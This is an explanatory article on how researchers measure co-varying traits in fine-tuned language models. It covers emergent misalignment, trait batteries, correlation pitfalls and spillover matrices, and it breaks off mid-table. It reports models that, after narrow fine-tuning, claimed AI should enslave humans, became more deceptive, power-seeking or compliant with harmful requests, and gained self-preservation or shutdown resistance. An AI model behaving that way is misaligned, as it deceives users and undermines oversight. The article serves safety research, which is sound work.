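# Measuring how traits vary together across fine-tuned language models

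## What does it mean for traits to move together across fine-tuned models?

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing language model to a task or a style of answering. It often changes more than developers intended. Researchers describe these changes in terms of traits, which are measurable tendencies in a model's behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception or power-seeking. Some papers call them "propensities". To learn which traits change together, researchers make many fine-tuned versions of a model, score each version on each trait, and look for traits whose scores rise and fall together. One reason to do this is that some dangerous traits are hard to test for, and an easier test of a related trait could serve as a warning.

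The best-known case of unintended change is emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with code and the response contained a security hole, with no warning. The fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. Its answers also changed on questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The misaligned answers included assertions that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology, and plainly harmful advice.

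Betley and colleagues trained comparison models to narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce similar misbehaviour, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. This led them to suspect that the intent implied by the examples matters more than the code. They also fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests. These models did so without becoming broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests.

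Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour outside that task, but one case cannot show which traits usually change together. One reason is that with only two models to compare, the original and the fine-tuned one, every trait that changed correlates perfectly with every other trait that changed, whatever the cause.

Different training data also moves different traits. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. The code-trained models were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, while the advice-trained models were more likely to give harmful recommendations. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, repeated the insecure-code training on eight open-weight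 models. The average misalignment rate on the original eight questions was 0.00, but discriminatory answers rose by 18% of the maximum possible increase, a pattern that could not have been predicted from the GPT-4o result. Training on code of any kind may explain part of this rise, since one of the eight models also shifted noticeably after training on secure code.

### How researchers make and score a variant

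A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Developers then fine-tune the base model into a chat assistant. Most trait experiments fine-tune such an assistant again, and each resulting version is called a variant. Many papers also call the assistant they start from the "base model", but "starting model" is less ambiguous.

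In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies demonstrations, which are prompts with finished responses, and adjusts the model's weights to make those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a grader gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded responses more probable. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, used both methods on the same 24 traits. For each trait, they fine-tuned a model on 50 demonstrations. In separate runs, they used a score for the trait itself as the reward and trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates several responses to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. A reward contains much less information than a written response, but Wang and colleagues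 obtained emergent misalignment from reinforcement learning as well.

Retraining a whole model for each of dozens of variants would take a lot of compute. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, it learns two thin matrices and adds their product to W. The correction is called an adapter, a small file that researchers can attach to the starting model or remove. Domingues and colleagues trained 104 adapters this way, one for each pairing of eight models with thirteen datasets.

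To score a trait, researchers give each variant the same fixed set of prompts. Usually another language model, the LLM judge, then grades the responses against a written rubric. Betley and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate the harm in each answer from 0 to 100, and a similar judge to filter out incoherent answers. To study many traits, researchers need a battery of tests, with at least one per trait, and they run the whole battery on every variant.

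*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) distinguishes between a trait score and a trait level. A trait score, s(x, a), is given to a single response a to a single prompt x. The trait level is a model's average trait score over prompts and responses, weighted by how probable each pair is: T = Σ Pr(x, a) · s(x, a). Researchers estimate the level from a sample because they can't sum over every possible response. Here, a variant's score on a trait means this estimated average.

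### From scores to a correlation

The data form a table with one row per variant and one column per trait. The numbers below are invented.

| | Sycophancy | Power-seeking | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Variant 1 | 70 | 22 | 24 |
| Variant 2 | 50 | 12 | 45 |
| Variant 3 | 40 | 16 | 18 |
| Variant 4 | 20 | 6 | 21 |

A shift is a variant's score minus the starting model's score. The four variants' shifts are +30, +10, 0 and −20 for sycophancy, and +12, +2, +6 and −4 for power-seeking. If the trainer of variant 1 targeted only sycophancy, the variant's +12 shift in power-seeking is spillover, which is a shift in a trait that the training did not target.

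Covariance measures whether two columns vary together. For each variant, we subtract the average shift on each trait from the variant's own shift, then multiply the two differences. Here the averages are +5 and +4, and the products are 200, −10, −10 and 200. Their sum, 380, divided by one less than the number of variants, gives a covariance of about 127. This number is hard to interpret alone because it depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing it by the product of the two columns' standard deviations gives the Pearson correlation, r, which is always between −1 and +1. In this table r is 0.90. The Spearman correlation, ρ, applies the same calculation to ranks instead of scores. It measures whether the two traits keep the same order, not whether they follow a straight line, and one extreme variant affects it less. Here it is 0.80, because variants 2 and 3 swap places between the two rankings.

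Neither measure depends on the average shift. If every variant became more sycophantic and more power-seeking, but by unrelated amounts, the correlation would be near zero even though both traits had risen in every variant. A rise like this, which appears whatever trait the training targeted, is called drift, and a correlation alone does not show it. For variants of a single starting model, correlating scores gives the same r as correlating plain shifts, because subtracting the same number from every score for a trait leaves r unchanged. The two results can differ when a study combines several starting models.

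### Four quantities with one name

Papers use "trait correlation" for at least four calculations. The formula is the same in all of them; the rows of the table differ.

| Each row is | What the correlation tells |
|---|---|
| An unrelated model | Whether models with more of trait A than other models also have more of trait B |
| A variant of one base model | Whether fine-tuning that changes A in this model usually changes B |
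| A checkpoint (a copy saved partway through one training run) | Whether A and B change in step as this run goes on |
| A response of one model | Whether the responses that show A are also the ones that show B |

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports correlations across 37 unrelated models on several measures related to whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Only one of the 15 pairwise correlations remained significant, the one between detecting evaluations and resisting harmful-request framing (−0.79), and it hardly changed after adjusting for model size. But these models differ in their training data and much else, so the correlation gives no reason to expect that fine-tuning one of them to spot tests would lower its resistance.

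To measure how traits move together across fine-tuned models, each row of the data has to be a variant of the same base model. Hunter and colleagues assembled 73 to 89 altered versions of each of three models, some fine-tuned and some only prompted to behave differently. Every version within a set has the same pretraining, so the differences come from the later fine-tuning or prompting. How traits vary together across these versions matters most for predicting the side effects of fine-tuning.

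One fine-tuning run can supply many rows of data if each checkpoint counts as a row, but the checkpoints are successive states of the same model, so any two traits that trend during training will correlate. Betley and colleagues tested an open coding model every 10 steps during fine-tuning. For roughly the first 40 steps, the probabilities it gave to misaligned choices changed rapidly whether the training code was secure or insecure, and the two groups diverged only after that. Two measures that both change during those early steps would correlate even in a run on harmless data.

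Two traits can correlate positively across variants but negatively across responses. Suppose there are three variants, and no response from any of them both flatters and boasts. Each trait appears in 10% of the first variant's responses, 20% of the second's and 30% of the third's. The correlation between the two traits' rates across variants is +1, but within each variant the traits correlate negatively across responses because they never appear together.

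Soubki and colleagues derive an exact link between responses and training. If the scoring rule stays fixed, the change in a trait's level over one update equals the covariance, across responses, between a response's trait score and the factor by which the update multiplied that response's probability. This covariance relates a trait to the effect of training, so the covariance between two traits cannot replace it.

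Psychologists face the same difficulty with people, because a correlation between individuals need not hold within them. In *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) give the example that faster people are generally more accurate, yet each person makes more mistakes when hurrying. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes data in which fear and avoidance correlated only positively between people. Within individuals the pattern varied, and a few were apparently more likely to approach a situation when afraid.

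### Two families in one pool

A small example shows how much the answers can differ. Two families each contain three variants of their own base model. In family 1, the scores on traits A and B are (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1). In family 2, they are (6, 8), (7, 7) and (8, 6). Within each family, B falls by one point for every point A rises, so the correlation is −1. Across all six variants, the Pearson correlation is +0.81 and the Spearman correlation is +0.54.

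The reversal comes from the distance between the families. Family 1 averages 2 on both traits and family 2 averages 7. That gap contributes +37.5 to the sum of products in the pooled covariance, while variation within the families contributes −4. The +0.81 correctly describes these six models as a group, but it would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know what happens to B when fine-tuning raises A.

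Kievit and colleagues cite a simulation in which complete reversals appeared in 1.67% of simple random tables, so they are uncommon but not extremely rare. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) contains a real example involving language models, though on a different subject: whether a measure of similarity between languages predicts how well a skill carries over from one to another. The correlation was −0.18 across 396 pooled results, but positive within each of the three models, between +0.37 and +0.60. The model with the highest average on the similarity measure also had the lowest average accuracy, and in the pooled results this difference between models outweighed the positive correlations within them.

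Using shifts removes part of the problem. If the two starting models in the invented example scored (2, 2) and (7, 7), subtracting those scores gives both families the same three points, and the pooled correlation returns to −1. But families can also differ in how easily fine-tuning shifts them. In the study by Domingues and colleagues, the average shift towards misbehaviour ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, on a scale where 1 is the worst attainable result. If a pool combines a model that shifts on nearly every trait with one that shifts on none, almost any two traits will appear related.

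Domingues and colleagues subtract each training dataset's average profile before they correlate traits, which removes differences between datasets but not differences between the eight starting models. Their correlations therefore partly reflect which models are susceptible to a given kind of training. Subtracting each model's own average would come closer to measuring which traits move together within one model.

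### What a correlation leaves open

Suppose a study avoids these traps. It uses one base model and many variants, and finds that shifts in sycophancy and power-seeking correlate at +0.6. Several explanations remain possible, and more than one may hold at once:

- One trait affects the other. A model that has learnt to please might also accept more power when a user offers it.
- The training data carries both. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that their training examples never cleanly show one trait alone.
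- Both have a common internal cause. Wang and colleagues identified "misaligned persona" features in GPT-4o's internal activity, and strengthening them produced misaligned answers.
- General capability changed. A variant that lost skill during fine-tuning may do worse on several tests at once.
- The tests have the same method. If both are multiple-choice, a habit of picking the first option could move both scores.
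- The same judge graded both traits, and its overall impression of a response coloured both grades.
- It is chance. A battery of 24 traits contains 276 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about 14 of them would pass as significant even if no two traits were related.

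## How do you measure many traits after each fine-tune?

When researchers build the battery, they can rule out some of these explanations or at least make them testable. They choose the traits, write or collect prompts, write a rubric for each trait, remove prompts that would mislead, score the starting model, and then score every variant on the same prompts. Domingues and colleagues built a battery called EMERGE, which tests eight behaviours with 3,202 prompts, and explained their reasons for most of these steps. They ran it on their 104 variants and on a second set of variants trained on harmless data.

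### Traits and prompts

The eight behaviours are abusive content, anti-human sentiment, deception, discrimination, hallucination, sycophancy, dangerous content, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (CBRN). All eight are faults, so a variant that gets worse in some general way may score higher on all of them. Hunter and colleagues' 24 traits also include harmless or welcome ones, such as cooperation and caring about animals, which let them check whether training for a welcome trait also raises a dangerous one.

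Picking traits because they shifted in a first run tends to exaggerate the size of the shift. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tested seven traits, then kept the two that had shifted most clearly, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, and wrote new questions for both. Harmful training lowered the share of aligned answers on self-interest by about 18 percentage points in the first run and by 12 on the new questions.

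Domingues and colleagues took their prompts from published benchmarks, about 400 for each behaviour. This saves work but also brings in any faults in the benchmarks. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, audited a deception benchmark whose developers had reported 97.1% agreement with human raters. They found that 18% of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to judge the answer. Prompts borrowed for different behaviours can also overlap. EMERGE's dangerous-content set includes 20 requests about chemical and biological harm, although CBRN is a separate behaviour.

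One trait name can also cover several tendencies. EMERGE's sycophancy score combines three tests. On a scale where 1 is the worst possible shift, the average shift was 0.25 when users stated their political views before asking a political question, 0.13 when they asserted a wrong answer, and almost zero when they replied "Are you sure?" to a correct answer. A correlation with "sycophancy" therefore depends on the mix of tests.

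Researchers who write their own prompts have more control. For each question, Hunter and colleagues generated two reference answers, one showing the trait strongly and one weakly. Kaplan wrote 30 questions for each of the two traits, had another model rephrase each question six ways, and checked them against written criteria. One criterion was that no reasonable reviewer would dispute the aligned answer.

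### Rubrics, refusals and judges

Many studies of emergent misalignment use one broad rubric. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), for instance, the judge gives a rating from "completely misaligned with human values" to "perfectly aligned". EMERGE has a separate rubric for each behaviour. In its discrimination test, a scenario mentions two people but doesn't contain enough information to answer a question about them. A response scores 100 if it says nobody could tell, and 0 if it picks someone by stereotype. A response counts as misaligned if it scores below 30, and the share of misaligned responses is the variant's rate for that behaviour.

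The cutoff affects the result. When Gupta and colleagues re-scored a fixed set of responses, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the cutoff counted. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports, in a similar check on a training method that reduces misalignment, that the average reduction grew from 1.6 to 6.7 percentage points as the cutoff rose from 20 to 40. At least 96% of runs showed a reduction at every cutoff, so the direction of a shift is more trustworthy than its size. Hunter and colleagues avoid a cutoff by averaging the judge's scores.

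Refusals need their own scoring rule. For dangerous, abusive, anti-human and CBRN content, refusing is the right response, so Domingues and colleagues count refusals as aligned. For the other four behaviours they leave refusals out, because a refusal contains no answer for the judge to compare with the reference answer. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 requests and answers 40, 10 of them harmfully. Its rate of harmful responses is 10% if refusals count and 25% if they don't. If fine-tuning makes it answer 80 requests, 20 of them harmfully, the first rate doubles to 20% and the second stays at 25%. A variant that only refuses less often can therefore score higher at once on all four EMERGE behaviours where refusals count, which is one reason to report the refusal rate separately.

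A fine-tuned model may also produce rambling or broken text, which a judge could mistake for misbehaviour. EMERGE's judges rate coherence separately, and Domingues and colleagues drop responses that score 50 or below. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) uses rubrics that separate refusals and poor-quality answers from misaligned ones. Hunter and colleagues first have their judge rate whether a response gives any evidence about the trait, and discard responses rated below 50.

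The share of coherent responses from Qwen3-8B fell by 26.5 percentage points on average, so dropping incoherent responses meant measuring its shifts on a smaller and possibly unusual set of answers. Domingues and colleagues repeated the calculation using only prompts for which both the starting model and the variant had a usable response. Ranking the results by the new shifts gave almost exactly the same order.

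Two models from different developers, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1-mini, judged every response. Domingues and colleagues calculated each shift separately for each judge and then averaged the two, so a 40 from one judge didn't have to mean the same as a 40 from the other. The judges agreed well with each other, with a kappa of 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed less with a human annotator, with a kappa of about 0.6 on average and 0.30 for CBRN, though each behaviour had only about 22 human-labelled test responses.

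### Removing prompts that mislead

Some prompts test what the variant was trained to do. Asking a model trained on insecure code for malware, for instance, reveals little about spillover. Domingues and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort all their prompts into 15 subject areas, then checked the results manually. For each dataset, they removed every prompt whose subject appeared in the training data, even in a single example. They exempted the catch-all category "other". *Conditional misalignment* (2026) filters responses instead. In its tests of models trained partly on insecure code, a judge identifies answers that consist of code, and the analysis excludes them.

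Under the stricter rule, only 49 of the 400 CBRN prompts remained after training on incorrect science answers. Domingues and colleagues report a behaviour only if at least 100 prompts remain. Of the 832 possible scores (104 variants on eight behaviours), 80 are missing for this reason or because the training targeted the behaviour directly. All 80 are for hallucination, sycophancy or CBRN, so correlations involving those three use fewer variants.

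A prompt can also elicit a trait other than the one it is meant to test. If the questions about power-seeking also invite boasting, power-seeking and narcissism may appear to move together because of the questions. Hunter and colleagues looked for such prompts in five stages:

1. They checked that the judge for each trait gives no score to a clearly irrelevant answer.
2. They scored every reference answer on every other trait.
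3. They removed a question if its strong and weak reference answers differed too much on more than one unintended trait.
4. A model rewrote the removed questions, and they kept the version with the least overlap.
5. They generated new questions, using the surviving ones as examples, until each test was back to its intended size.

The resulting battery has 3,683 test questions. The third stage can keep a question that strongly elicits exactly one unintended trait, which is a problem for studying pairs of traits. If many power-seeking questions also elicit narcissism but no other unintended trait, the filter would miss them. Also, most of the reference answers came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a fine-tuned variant might answer quite differently.

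Filtering can also remove too many questions. Power-seeking and self-preservation are inherently related, so removing every question that involves both would artificially lower their measured correlation.

### Scoring variants under the same conditions

Domingues and colleagues scored each starting model on all the prompts, then compared it with each variant only on the prompts that remained for that variant's training data. Subtracting the starting score removes misbehaviour that was already there but not the effects of fine-tuning itself, so they also trained matched controls. For twelve of the thirteen datasets, the control used the same prompts with good answers in place of bad ones. The average shift was 0.233 for the variants trained on bad answers and −0.023 for the controls.

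The controls changed the result for deception considerably. Variants trained on bad answers shifted by 0.429 on average, while the controls shifted by −0.114, becoming less deceptive. The difference of 0.543 is a better estimate of the effect of training on bad answers.

The insecure-code dataset is the exception. Its control, secure code, shares fewer than 5% of its prompts. Ministral-3-14B shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code, and no other control produced a shift above 0.090.

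If the matched control is trained on ordinary, correct advice, you can't tell whether bad answers have an effect because they are bad or because they are unusual. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but odd data and found that 5.88% of its coherent answers were misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after training on scatological material.

Every variant also has to run with the same settings. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, on medical advice that was 75% harmful. With reasoning on, the fine-tuned model gave aligned answers on self-interest 1.2 percentage points less often than a control trained only on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points. Domingues and colleagues switched reasoning off in every model that had it, so their results may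 not describe how those models behave when they reason first.

EMERGE also includes three tests of general capability that need no judge: multiple-choice science questions, school mathematics problems, and instruction-following tasks that a program can check. If their average score falls by more than five percentage points while misbehaviour rises, Domingues and colleagues flag the result as possibly due to lost capability.

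### How far the eight models shifted

Ministral-3-14B shifted the most on average (0.565), followed by Llama-3.3-70B (0.306), four models at 0.197 to 0.236, Gemma-4-31B (0.079), and Qwen3.8-27B (0.001). Model size didn't explain the order. Lost capability may explain part of Ministral's shift, since its capability score fell by 6.7 points. But Gemma-3-4B's score fell by 5.9 points, and it shifted by only 0.217.

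Oddly, Qwen3.8-27B's misalignment rate only went from 0.135 to 0.137, although the training had converged and the adapters were active during testing. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the model's design is responsible. Only 16 of its 64 layers use standard attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. The other 48 pass information between tokens in a different way, and the adapters did not modify that part of the model.

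A hybrid design can't be the whole explanation. A community model card, *Qwen3.8 27B*, describes the model as having the Qwen3.5 family's architecture, and Hunter and colleagues and Kaplan both used LoRA to produce clear shifts in Qwen3.5-9B. But Kaplan's adapters covered all linear layers, so the choice of layers could still matter. The studies also used different data and training settings.

Qwen3.8-27B seems to have barely learnt the behaviours it was trained on, so its results are not evidence that it resists spillover. Training on hallucinated answers shifted its hallucination score by 0.000, and training on sycophantic answers shifted its sycophancy score by −0.001. For Llama-3.3-70B the corresponding shifts were 0.974 and 0.224. These checks used only 23 and 71 prompts, all on subjects absent from the training data. A variant that hasn't learnt its trained behaviour provides no information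 about which traits move together. Hunter and colleagues exclude runs that fail to move their target trait by a set minimum, which removed 24 of the 240.

Domingues and colleagues trained each variant with only one random seed (the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the training examples). Their confidence intervals therefore account for variation across prompts but not across repeated training runs. Kaplan repeated three fine-tunes with a second seed and got similar results, but these covered only two models and one kind of data.

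### Three scales for a shift

So far, most of the shifts here have been on EMERGE's own scale, which adjusts for the starting rate. If r is a behaviour's rate in the starting model and r′ its rate in the variant, there are three common ways to express the change:

- The raw shift is r′ − r.
- The headroom shift is (r′ − r) / (1 − r), the fraction of the possible increase that actually happened. EMERGE uses this one.
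- The logit shift is ln(r′ / (1 − r′)) − ln(r / (1 − r)), the change in the logarithm of the odds.

| Change in rate | Raw | Headroom | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.69 |
| 0.60 to 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The two changes are equal in raw terms. The second is larger on the headroom scale, because it uses up a fifth of the remaining room. The first is larger on the logit scale, because it multiplies the odds by more than five, while the second multiplies them by about 1.4.

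The same thing happens with real data. Ministral's anti-human rate rose by 0.462 on average and its deception rate by 0.273. But the anti-human rate started at zero and the deception rate at 0.578, so deception shifted more on the headroom scale, by 0.641 compared with 0.462.

The raw shift is the natural choice for estimating how many more bad answers users will see. The headroom scale makes traits with different starting rates easier to compare, but it treats rises and falls unequally. A rise can never exceed 1, but deception in Gemma-4-31B starts at 0.703, so a fall to zero would count as −2.37.

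Hunter and colleagues convert the judge's score s on each prompt to (s + 0.5) / 101, so that scores of 0 and 100 don't become infinite, and then take the logit. They average over prompts and divide by the standard deviation of the trait's logits. Before that division, a rise in score from 0 to 10 adds 3.15 and a rise from 50 to 60 adds 0.40, so small differences in how a judge scores nearly blameless answers can have a large effect.

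### How the scale changes a correlation

When all the variants come from one starting model and are tested on the same prompts, the headroom scale leaves every correlation unchanged, because it divides all the shifts in a trait by the same number. The scale matters when a study pools several starting models. Qwen3-8B's deception rate rose more than Gemma-4-31B's in raw terms (0.178 against 0.123) but less on the headroom scale (0.408 against 0.425). In EMERGE as a whole, though, switching to raw shifts barely changed how strongly the behaviours varied together.

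Converting rates to logits can change a Pearson correlation, even within one family, because it stretches some differences more than others. Take three invented variants with rates of 0.01, 0.10 and 0.50 on trait A and 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40 on trait B. The correlation is +0.34 for the rates and −0.03 for their logits. The Spearman correlation is the same for both, because taking logits doesn't change the order of the variants. Three variants are too few for either Pearson correlation to be informative, but even in a larger study, a correlation that appears on only one reasonable scale is weak evidence.

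### Floors and ceilings

Changing the scale can't recover a shift that the test couldn't measure. None of the eight starting models had an anti-human rate above 0.006, so fine-tuning could hardly lower it. This floor effect can hide a negative relation between two traits. If training that raises trait A would otherwise lower trait B, but B is already at zero, B doesn't move. A ceiling effect hides increases in the same way when a trait starts near its maximum.

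A floor effect can also produce a correlation. If nine of ten variants score 0 on two traits, and the tenth scores 40 on one and 30 on the other, the Pearson correlation is exactly +1, entirely because of the tenth variant.

A model's starting score also affects how small a shift the test can detect. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-9B gave the aligned answer to about 95% of Kaplan's self-interest questions, and its answers varied so little that the test could reliably detect a drop of about 3 points. Llama-3.1-8B gave the aligned answer about 63% of the time, and the smallest shifts the test could detect were 8 to 11 points.

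In one analysis, Hunter and colleagues call a trait a floor or ceiling trait if more than half of its starting scores are at most 5 or at least 95. They ignore near-zero shifts in these traits because the scores may have had no room to move in the relevant direction. Readers of a trait correlation table need each trait's starting scores to make the same check.

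## What happens to other traits when one is trained on purpose?

When a researcher compares finished models, a link between sycophancy and power-seeking could come from anything else that differs between them. The researcher can avoid this problem by fine-tuning one copy of a model on sycophantic answers and a matched control copy on ordinary answers to the same prompts. The two copies then differ only in the answers they were trained on and in random variation between runs. If their power-seeking differs by more than that variation, the sycophantic answers caused the difference.

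Sycophantic answers may also be longer, warmer or more confident than ordinary ones, and a model trained on them can learn those features too. To argue that sycophancy itself raises power-seeking, a researcher would need to see the same rise after training on several datasets that express sycophancy in different ways.

Reading training data does not reliably reveal what else it teaches a model. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search for datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in an unrelated area, such as making it resist being shut down. They found 6,575 such datasets, covering eight behaviours. In a test on 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers were right 63% of the time when predicting a behaviour that the data induced, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was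 right 86% of the time. Because the search looked specifically for surprising cases, the total is weak evidence of how common such side effects are in ordinary data.

### The spillover matrix

Hunter and colleagues induced each of their 24 traits in turn and measured all 24 every time. They used three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base model (Qwen3.5-9B-Base), and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They induced traits in four ways: supervised fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations, GRPO, a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the conversation) telling the model to show the trait, and eight example answers placed before each question. The last two are kinds of prompting and leave the model's weights unchanged.

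Hunter and colleagues used ten of the possible combinations of model and method. For seven traits, they also fine-tuned each model towards the opposite of the trait.

The results for one model and one method form a spillover matrix, with a row for each target trait and a column for each measured trait. Each cell contains the shift in trait B after inducing trait A:

S(A → B) = z_B(model after inducing A) − z_B(starting model)

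Here z_B is the standardised logit score for trait B, so a shift of +1 is one standard deviation. The diagonal contains the shifts in the target traits, and the other 552 cells contain the shifts in the other traits (the spillover).

A cell in the matrix gives the effect of training for trait A on trait B. The correlation between columns A and B shows whether runs that raise A also tend to raise B, whatever trait they targeted. This correlation is symmetric, but the effect of training for A on B can differ from the effect of training for B on A. For example, fine-tuning for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but fine-tuning for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Across all pairs, the effect in one direction predicted the effect in the other poorly after supervised fine-tuning (ρ = 0.18) and better after GRPO (ρ = 0.56).

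Training one trait usually had only small effects on the others. For each successful run, Hunter and colleagues divided the average absolute shift in the other 23 traits by the absolute shift in the target trait. The median ratio was 0.27 overall and between 0.20 and 0.31 for every method and type of model. Part of this is noise, which makes the average absolute shift positive even when no trait has changed.

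Some individual effects were much larger. These are the strongest cases in which fine-tuning for a seemingly harmless trait raised a worrying one in all three models:

| Trained for | Trait that rose | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Willingness to take risks | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.65 |
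| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

Oddly, the cooperation training lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each. The cause could be cooperation itself or something else in the 50 demonstrations. Agreement between the three models doesn't settle this, because all three learnt from the same demonstrations and could have picked up the same quirk.

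The spillover from supervised fine-tuning correlated at 0.71 between models, but at only 0.42 with the spillover from GRPO on the same model. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model written answers to imitate and GRPO doesn't, so some of the spillover from supervised fine-tuning may come from those answers. But the two methods differ in other ways too, and a model trained with GRPO can learn whatever habits the judge rewards.

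Hunter and colleagues did each run with only one random seed, so nobody knows how much an individual cell would change if they repeated the training. GPT-5.6-luna judged all the responses. A second judge re-scored 1,200 of them, and its scores correlated strongly with the first judge's overall (ρ = 0.92) but less so for one trait (0.69). Humans made only spot checks.

The matrices for the two chat assistants also lack rows for agreeableness, care for the user and care for animals. Supervised fine-tuning raised these traits in the base model but not in either assistant. The assistants probably scored high on them already. Their matrices therefore can't show how fine-tuning for kindness would affect the other traits.

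### Drift

The average of a column, excluding the diagonal, estimates that trait's drift, which is how much it shifts regardless of which trait was trained. On average, supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3.5-9B for other traits raised claims of sentience by 0.72 and compliance with harmful requests by 0.56, and lowered care for the user by 0.99.

To see how much of this drift comes from fine-tuning alone, Hunter and colleagues trained three more copies of each model on neutral data, built the same way but meant to induce "nothing in particular". In Qwen3.5-9B, the same three traits moved in the same directions, but by only 0.15, 0.15 and −0.34. Across all traits and models, drift and the neutral shifts correlated at 0.46, so neutral training explains some of the drift but not all of it. Perhaps answers that strongly express almost any trait pull a model away from its usual manner more than neutral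 answers do.

Qwen3.5-9B's traits drifted back towards those of its base model. Across the 24 traits, the drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model's scores and the assistant's. Hunter and colleagues suggest that almost any fine-tuning undoes part of the character that developers gave the assistant. The 0.88 is probably somewhat too high, because the drift and the difference both subtract the assistant's starting score, so any error in that score moves both in the same direction. Traits that start near one end of the scale also have more room to move towards the middle. After controlling for the starting score, the correlation was 0.72.

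Drift also appeared inside the models. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues measured how fine-tuning changed internal activity on 50 neutral prompts in 24 variants of Qwen3-8B-Base, each trained for a different trait. In all 276 pairs of variants, the two changes pointed partly in the same direction. A component common to all 24 changes made up about half the length of each.

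Drift doesn't change correlations if every variant drifts by the same amount, but it creates a correlation when some variants drift further than others, for instance because they were trained longer. In the invented example below, each variant has a neutral control that received the same amount of training.

| Variant | Trait A: shift | Control | Difference | Trait B: shift | Control | Difference |
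|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +13 | +10 | +3 | +4 | +5 | −1 |
| 2 | +17 | +20 | −3 | +13 | +10 | +3 |
| 3 | +27 | +30 | −3 | +12 | +15 | −3 |
| 4 | +43 | +40 | +3 | +21 | +20 | +1 |

The shifts in A and B correlate at 0.90. After subtracting each variant's control, the correlation is exactly zero, so the apparent link came entirely from drift. Subtracting the average control from every variant would have left the correlation at 0.90, so a few neutral runs per model are enough to measure the size of the drift but not to remove the correlations it creates. Hunter and colleagues subtract each method's average spillover before their factor analysis. This removes differences in drift between methods but not between runs that use the same method.

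The model that wrote the training data can have a similar effect. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers that three other models had written without being told to show any trait. When Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, Llama's trait scores moved towards Qwen3-8B's, and the shifts correlated at 0.90 with the differences between Qwen3-8B's scores and Llama's original ones. The correlation was 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.38 for Nemotron-120B, the last of which was no better than chance. If one model writes all the demonstrations in a study, every variant may pick up some of that model's traits, and the variants that learn the most from the data will pick up the most.

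### Training in both directions

Training a second variant towards the opposite of a trait is another way to separate the effect of the training content from drift. If drift pushes both variants the same way and the training content pushes them in opposite directions, subtracting one variant's shift from the other's cancels the drift.

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, trained models this way on the personality traits that psychologists call the Dark Triad: Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy. Their training data was tiny. For Machiavellianism it consisted of 36 questionnaire statements, each with the answer "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", whichever would give the highest score. The opposite variants learnt the reverse answers to the same statements. Lulla and colleagues did this with seven starting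 models and tested the results on a different questionnaire. These are the average shifts, on a five-point scale:

| Trained for | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | +1.49 | +0.95 | +1.70 |
| Narcissism | +1.08 | +1.04 | +1.20 |
| Psychopathy | +1.23 | +0.79 | +1.42 |

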